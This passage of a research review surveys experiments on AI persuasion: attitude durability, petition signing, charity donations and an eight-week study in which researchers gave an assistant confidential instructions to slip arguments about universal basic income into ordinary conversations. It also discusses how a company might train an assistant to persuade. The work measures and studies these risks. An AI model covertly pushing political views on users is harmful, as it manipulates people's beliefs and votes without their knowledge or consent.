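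If the effect disappeared completely in everyone who didn't return, the AI's later effect in the 2026 contest would fall to 0.69 × 1.9 = 1.3 points, or about 10 percent of the original. Lin and colleagues made the same assumption about the 16 percent of their participants who dropped out, and their estimate fell from 34 to 25 percent. This assumption is deliberately harsh, and people who didn't return could even have kept more of their new attitude than those who did.

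Dropout is a smaller problem for the comparison between AI and humans. People returned at similar rates whether the persuader was an AI or a human, and the AI's advantage remained when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample and calculated how far uneven dropout could have shifted the result. However, they did not preregister the follow-up.

### Whether a fast stream of claims fades sooner

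Petty and Cacioppo's model of careful and careless reading predicts that a change in attitude lasts longer when people have thought the argument through than when they have relied on a shortcut, because thinking connects the new view to other things they know. If the AI was more persuasive because its long, instant messages left people little time to think of objections, its effect should fade faster than the humans' effect.

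The follow-up found no sign of this. By then, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. Among the people who returned, the AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

This is fair evidence against a much faster decline, but a slightly faster one is still possible. If the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points and the humans' was 1.4, the smallest gap the interval allows, the AI would have kept 15 percent of its effect and the humans 19 percent. The AI and the humans also differed in much more than speed and length. A cleaner test would follow up several months after the conversation and compare the ordinary AI's effect with that of the constrained AI, which wrote short, slow messages.

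The one-month result for the 200-word message fits the prediction a little better, since people could read the message at their own pace and it kept a larger share of its effect than the conversation did. But the difference in shares is imprecise, and a conversation also lets people raise objections, which should encourage careful thought.

### Signing a petition

Attitudes may matter less to a campaign than whether people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition, for example to end the suffering of mother pigs or to oppose facial recognition. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

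The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed the petition form, which required their name, email address and consent to receive updates from the campaign. They also gave people chances to support the organisation behind the petition with money or effort.

| Outcome | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
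| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | – |

The money outcomes in the second row differ slightly between the two experiments. In the first, people could switch the money they had raised to another charity, and in the second they chose where to send 25 pence. The clicking result is the least secure, because it is no longer significant without a single petition about child poverty.

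In the first experiment, some models were told to give people facts about the issue, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study. Others received a persuasion instruction chosen at random from 200. The information strategy raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard units, compared with 0.07 for the random instructions, but their effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

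The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each. Giving facts about the issue was again among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model choose from all the others. The next largest effects on signing came from helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

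Facts about an issue still had a large effect on action, at 16.2 points. On average, they were about 4 points less effective than the other strategies, with a rough interval of 1 to 7 points for that gap. Since the first experiment found almost no gap, the safest conclusion is that these facts have no special advantage for prompting action, though they clearly have one for changing attitudes.

In both experiments, versions of the AI that people felt they had learned more from had larger effects on support for the petition (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). How much people felt they had learned had no clear relationship with signing it (−0.15 and −0.16).

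The paper goes further and describes effects on attitudes and behaviour as uncorrelated. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison between strategies, because estimates from so few versions are very uncertain. Standard 95 percent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship is quite possible.

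### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

One reason for the difference may be that the two outcomes depend on different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who did. For example, someone who rates a car ban at 90 out of 100 is already convinced but may never have got round to signing a petition, while someone who moves from 30 to 45 has changed their attitude a lot but still won't sign.

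Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the US election. An AI that argued for a candidate changed preferences mainly among the opponent's supporters. Among the candidate's own supporters, it raised the stated likelihood of voting, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 for Harris supporters. Intentions reported in a survey are weaker evidence of behaviour than a signature.

In a Canadian version of the experiment, Lin and colleagues also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. The share of people who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points when the AI arguing for him could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was told not to. The restriction made no clear difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in a Polish version. Using facts therefore sometimes affects which candidate people say they would choose, but not consistently,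 and this stated choice is close to an attitude.

### Raising money for charity

The last experiment in the 2026 contest tested whether an AI could also beat professionals at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a non-political conversation with an AI. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

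The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

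About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this choice. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so probably no more than about a third of its original advantage remained.

If an argument's effect fades, that matters less for a donation or a signature than for an attitude, because the charity keeps the money and the signature still counts. A change in attitude has to last until polling day to affect an election. A campaign that needs regular donors or volunteers would have to persuade people again each time.

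### Facts about an issue and facts about one's own action

The two behavioural results seem to conflict. An AI that concentrated on information was the least successful at getting signatures in the petition experiments, but in the charity experiment such an AI raised about three times as much money as the professionals.

The instructions specified different kinds of detail, though. "Last year's trial cut crashes by 30 percent" helps a reader decide whether a car ban is a good idea. "The council must debate any petition with 1,000 signatures, and this one has 960" shows what the reader's own signature would achieve. The second fact gives someone who already favours the ban a reason to sign today, while the first gives them little new reason to act. A count of checkable claims would treat the two sentences alike.

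This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The petition study tested eight strategies, including one based on facts about the impact of individual actions. That strategy's effect on signing was somewhere between 16.2 points, the lowest of the eight, and 20.6, the third highest, so impact facts weren't outstandingly effective there. The charity experiment didn't test an AI that used general facts about child poverty, or one that used no facts, so the AI may have outperformed the canvassers because of its speed, the length of its messages or its skill.

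The participants' ratings suggest that facts weren't the only influence. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of prompting action that the researchers asked about. The gap was 10.3 points for giving information about impact, 12.6 for getting people to make increasingly large commitments, and 15.0 for helping them plan what to do. People who had just decided to give may have rated everything about their conversation partner more highly, so these gaps can't show which part of the conversation persuaded them.

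## Persuasion when people use chatbots for their own purposes

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In everyday use, an AI can argue about a policy only if the user or the AI brings it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the second possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their assistant inserted arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks and barely changed people's views. One open conversation on the same topic had about ten times the effect.

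### An assistant with secret instructions

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. For the first four weeks, they got used to the platform by doing paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their trust in it rose slightly over that period.

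The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- **Asides (1,422 people):** the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against the person's view on basic income when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences.
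- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **Open conversation (632 people):** the assistant had no such instruction either, but at the end a separate chatbot in the final survey argued against the person's view.

The other two groups chatted with the survey's chatbot about autumn. During the eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

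Basic income came up less often than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the asides group had encountered it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and a set of suggested questions about money on the platform, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the asides group's conversations.

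### How far attitudes moved

The table compares each treatment with its control group. Positive effects are movements toward the side the AI argued.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of asides | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same result on a 5-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for paying $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
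| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |

The effect of the asides was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = .025), which Velez and colleagues had planned in advance. The asides may therefore have had no effect, and the interval rules out a large one.

One explanation for the small effect is that 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic. Dividing the average effect by the share who did gives an estimate of how far those people moved:

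0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057, or about 0.06 SD

This assumes that the secret instruction had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, which is plausible because the assistant otherwise worked the same way for everyone. Velez and colleagues used a stricter calculation that counted only people whose assistant had argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136).

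The open conversation's effect was still more than five times as large. Lack of exposure therefore explains only a factor of about 2 in the tenfold gap.

### Brief asides and a sustained argument

The asides were much shorter than the open argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a conversation with an aside, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

But the number of words probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. People whose assistant argued its side at least once had about 2.7 such conversations on average, so they may have read roughly 150 words of argument in total, about 70 percent of the 212 words in the open conversation. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, these people should have moved by about 0.25 SD, but the estimate was 0.07 SD. The calculation is rough because it multiplies an average by a median. The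 word counts also leave out sentences that argued the case without naming basic income, which were probably more common in the open conversations.

An argument may therefore be less persuasive when an AI delivers it in pieces during conversations about other things. Someone who asks for help with a tax form wants to finish the form and may skim a remark about basic income. In the open conversation, the policy was the only subject, and the AI could answer objections.

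Some of the asides were also half-hearted. Asides against basic income often acknowledged its benefits first, while asides in favour usually argued for it directly. The asides moved opponents of basic income toward it by 0.057 SD and supporters away from it by 0.022 SD, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD, so supporters weren't harder to persuade in general.

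The timing also differed, since the survey measured attitudes straight after the open conversation, but some people had read their last aside weeks earlier, and the effects of single conversations fade. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24 percent of respondents who had given the assistant an opening to mention basic income in the day before the survey. For them, the asides had an effect of 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect.

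Recency may therefore matter, but this is a weak test of it. The researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data, and people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from those who don't. By the researchers' count, the assistant also used only about 11 percent of openings to mention the topic, so many people in this group hadn't read an aside that day.

Velez and colleagues also found no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations suggested that they would give the assistant more chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase the effect, because the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third if every persuasive conversation added the same amount. By a rough calculation, the interval for that comparison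 extends almost 0.09 SD either way.

### When the researchers directed people to the topic

A few weeks earlier, during the familiarisation period, the researchers had tested a secret instruction under conditions closer to a survey experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, they instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health, using the strongest evidence and without volunteering any harms. For the others, it gave a balanced account. Neither version's replies were limited to one or two sentences.

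The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 SD further toward its position than the balanced one did (interval 0.10 to 0.24). That is more than twice the exposure-adjusted effect of the asides about basic income. The difference shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer detectable.

So an AI's arguments can still be persuasive when it has a concealed aim, if people are discussing the subject anyway. It is less clear how much the choice of topic contributed. The test was not preregistered, and social media is a different issue from basic income. The balanced version also mentioned benefits of social media, so it may have moved people in the same direction and reduced the difference.

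### The cost of getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it.

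Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025, with videos of people making the same case. The first experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher, and the second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation and was about as persuasive as the videos.

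To study the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. They assumed that each conversation would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points in the longer term, as their first experiment had found. Persuading one voter would then take 20 conversations:

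$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74

Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey panel Prolific reduced it to $48. The comparable figure for YouTube video advertisements was $100.

The cost comparison between chatbots and video advertising depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect is assumed to remain when people watch at home, where they pay less attention than in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14 percent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 percent. With the median, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge both choices, but because of them the figures can't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

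Their evidence about reach is stronger. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (under 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

AI models have since become more persuasive in surveys. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le found that seven newer models outperformed campaign advertisements. This means models are better at persuading people who are already paying attention, but not at getting people's attention. Simon likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

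The basic income experiment supports this side of the dispute, and the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. A comparison with a pilot study suggests that the choice of participants may contribute to this. In the pilot, a single conversation about basic income on Prolific had an effect of 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters on the researchers' own platform. Regular survey participants may be easier to persuade, or more willing to engage with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues noticed that participants from Prolific engaged more than those from Meta.

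A company that controls a popular assistant doesn't need to buy attention, but arguing at length could drive users away. People in the asides group trusted the platform and used it about as much as the control group did, but they found it slightly more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Longer arguments would be more noticeable. Velez and colleagues reran 437 of the group's opening messages with the instruction for open persuasion, then scored the replies using a model that predicts users' preferences. The original replies scored 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones. These are predicted preferences, not real users' reactions, but they suggest that the long arguments that work best in surveys are hard to use on people who asked about something else.

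### How often people ask about politics

Exposure is less limited when users raise the subject themselves. The best counts come from conversations with Claude in the United States. The first row below is from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzes data released by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The September figures are from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the Election Day figures are from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

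| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| One week in September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| One week in September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| One week in September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

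The first two figures differ so much because Free Systems counted a single category out of 189, while Anthropic included any conversation that touched on politics or social issues. Both found that people mostly want information. In the spring data, only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

People talk to chatbots about politics more when an election is near. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20 percent. Between late September and Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold.

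A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If everyone has 100 conversations a month, and one person in ten has five about politics, then only 0.5 percent of conversations are political, but 10 percent of people have had one. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults, in which 9 percent had used chatbots for political information in the four weeks before the July 2024 election and 54 percent had used television.

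These counts are about politics, so they don't show how often people ask for moral advice like that in the trolley experiments. They also can't show whether the answers changed anybody's mind. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the general point that chat logs record realistic behaviour but are not designed to identify its causes.

### Trusted assistants and people who want advice

Survey experiments could also understate an AI's influence, because they usually test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated chatbot use, participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, and felt closer to it, whether or not it was personalised. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but note that such long-term use would be expensive for a campaign.

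The basic income experiment tested part of this idea. Participants had used the assistant for four weeks before the asides began, and those who trusted it moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .38). The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew, but most people saw no asides until the last three weeks, so little exposure could have accumulated.

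The researchers also did not test a long argument about basic income from an assistant people already knew. The open conversation was with a new chatbot in the survey, and the assistant people had used for weeks made only brief remarks. The social media test came closer, but the researchers chose the topic. The study is therefore good evidence about covert asides, but much weaker evidence about somebody who asks a trusted assistant for advice and reads a long answer.

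People who ask chatbots about politics may be hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in politics and firm in their views. That seems likely for well-known issues and candidates, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which receive less publicity. Many voters start with no opinion on these, so even a short answer could decide their vote.

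The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 54-year-old Democrat in California who felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. An assistant can influence a vote like this without changing the person's values, through which facts it includes about each candidate and how it relates them to those values.

Some features of the basic income experiment also make its result hard to apply to real attempts at covert influence. The researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the effect might be smaller on a more divisive one. But they kept the assistant restrained and didn't train it specifically to persuade, which a determined company could do. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious than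 ordinary users.
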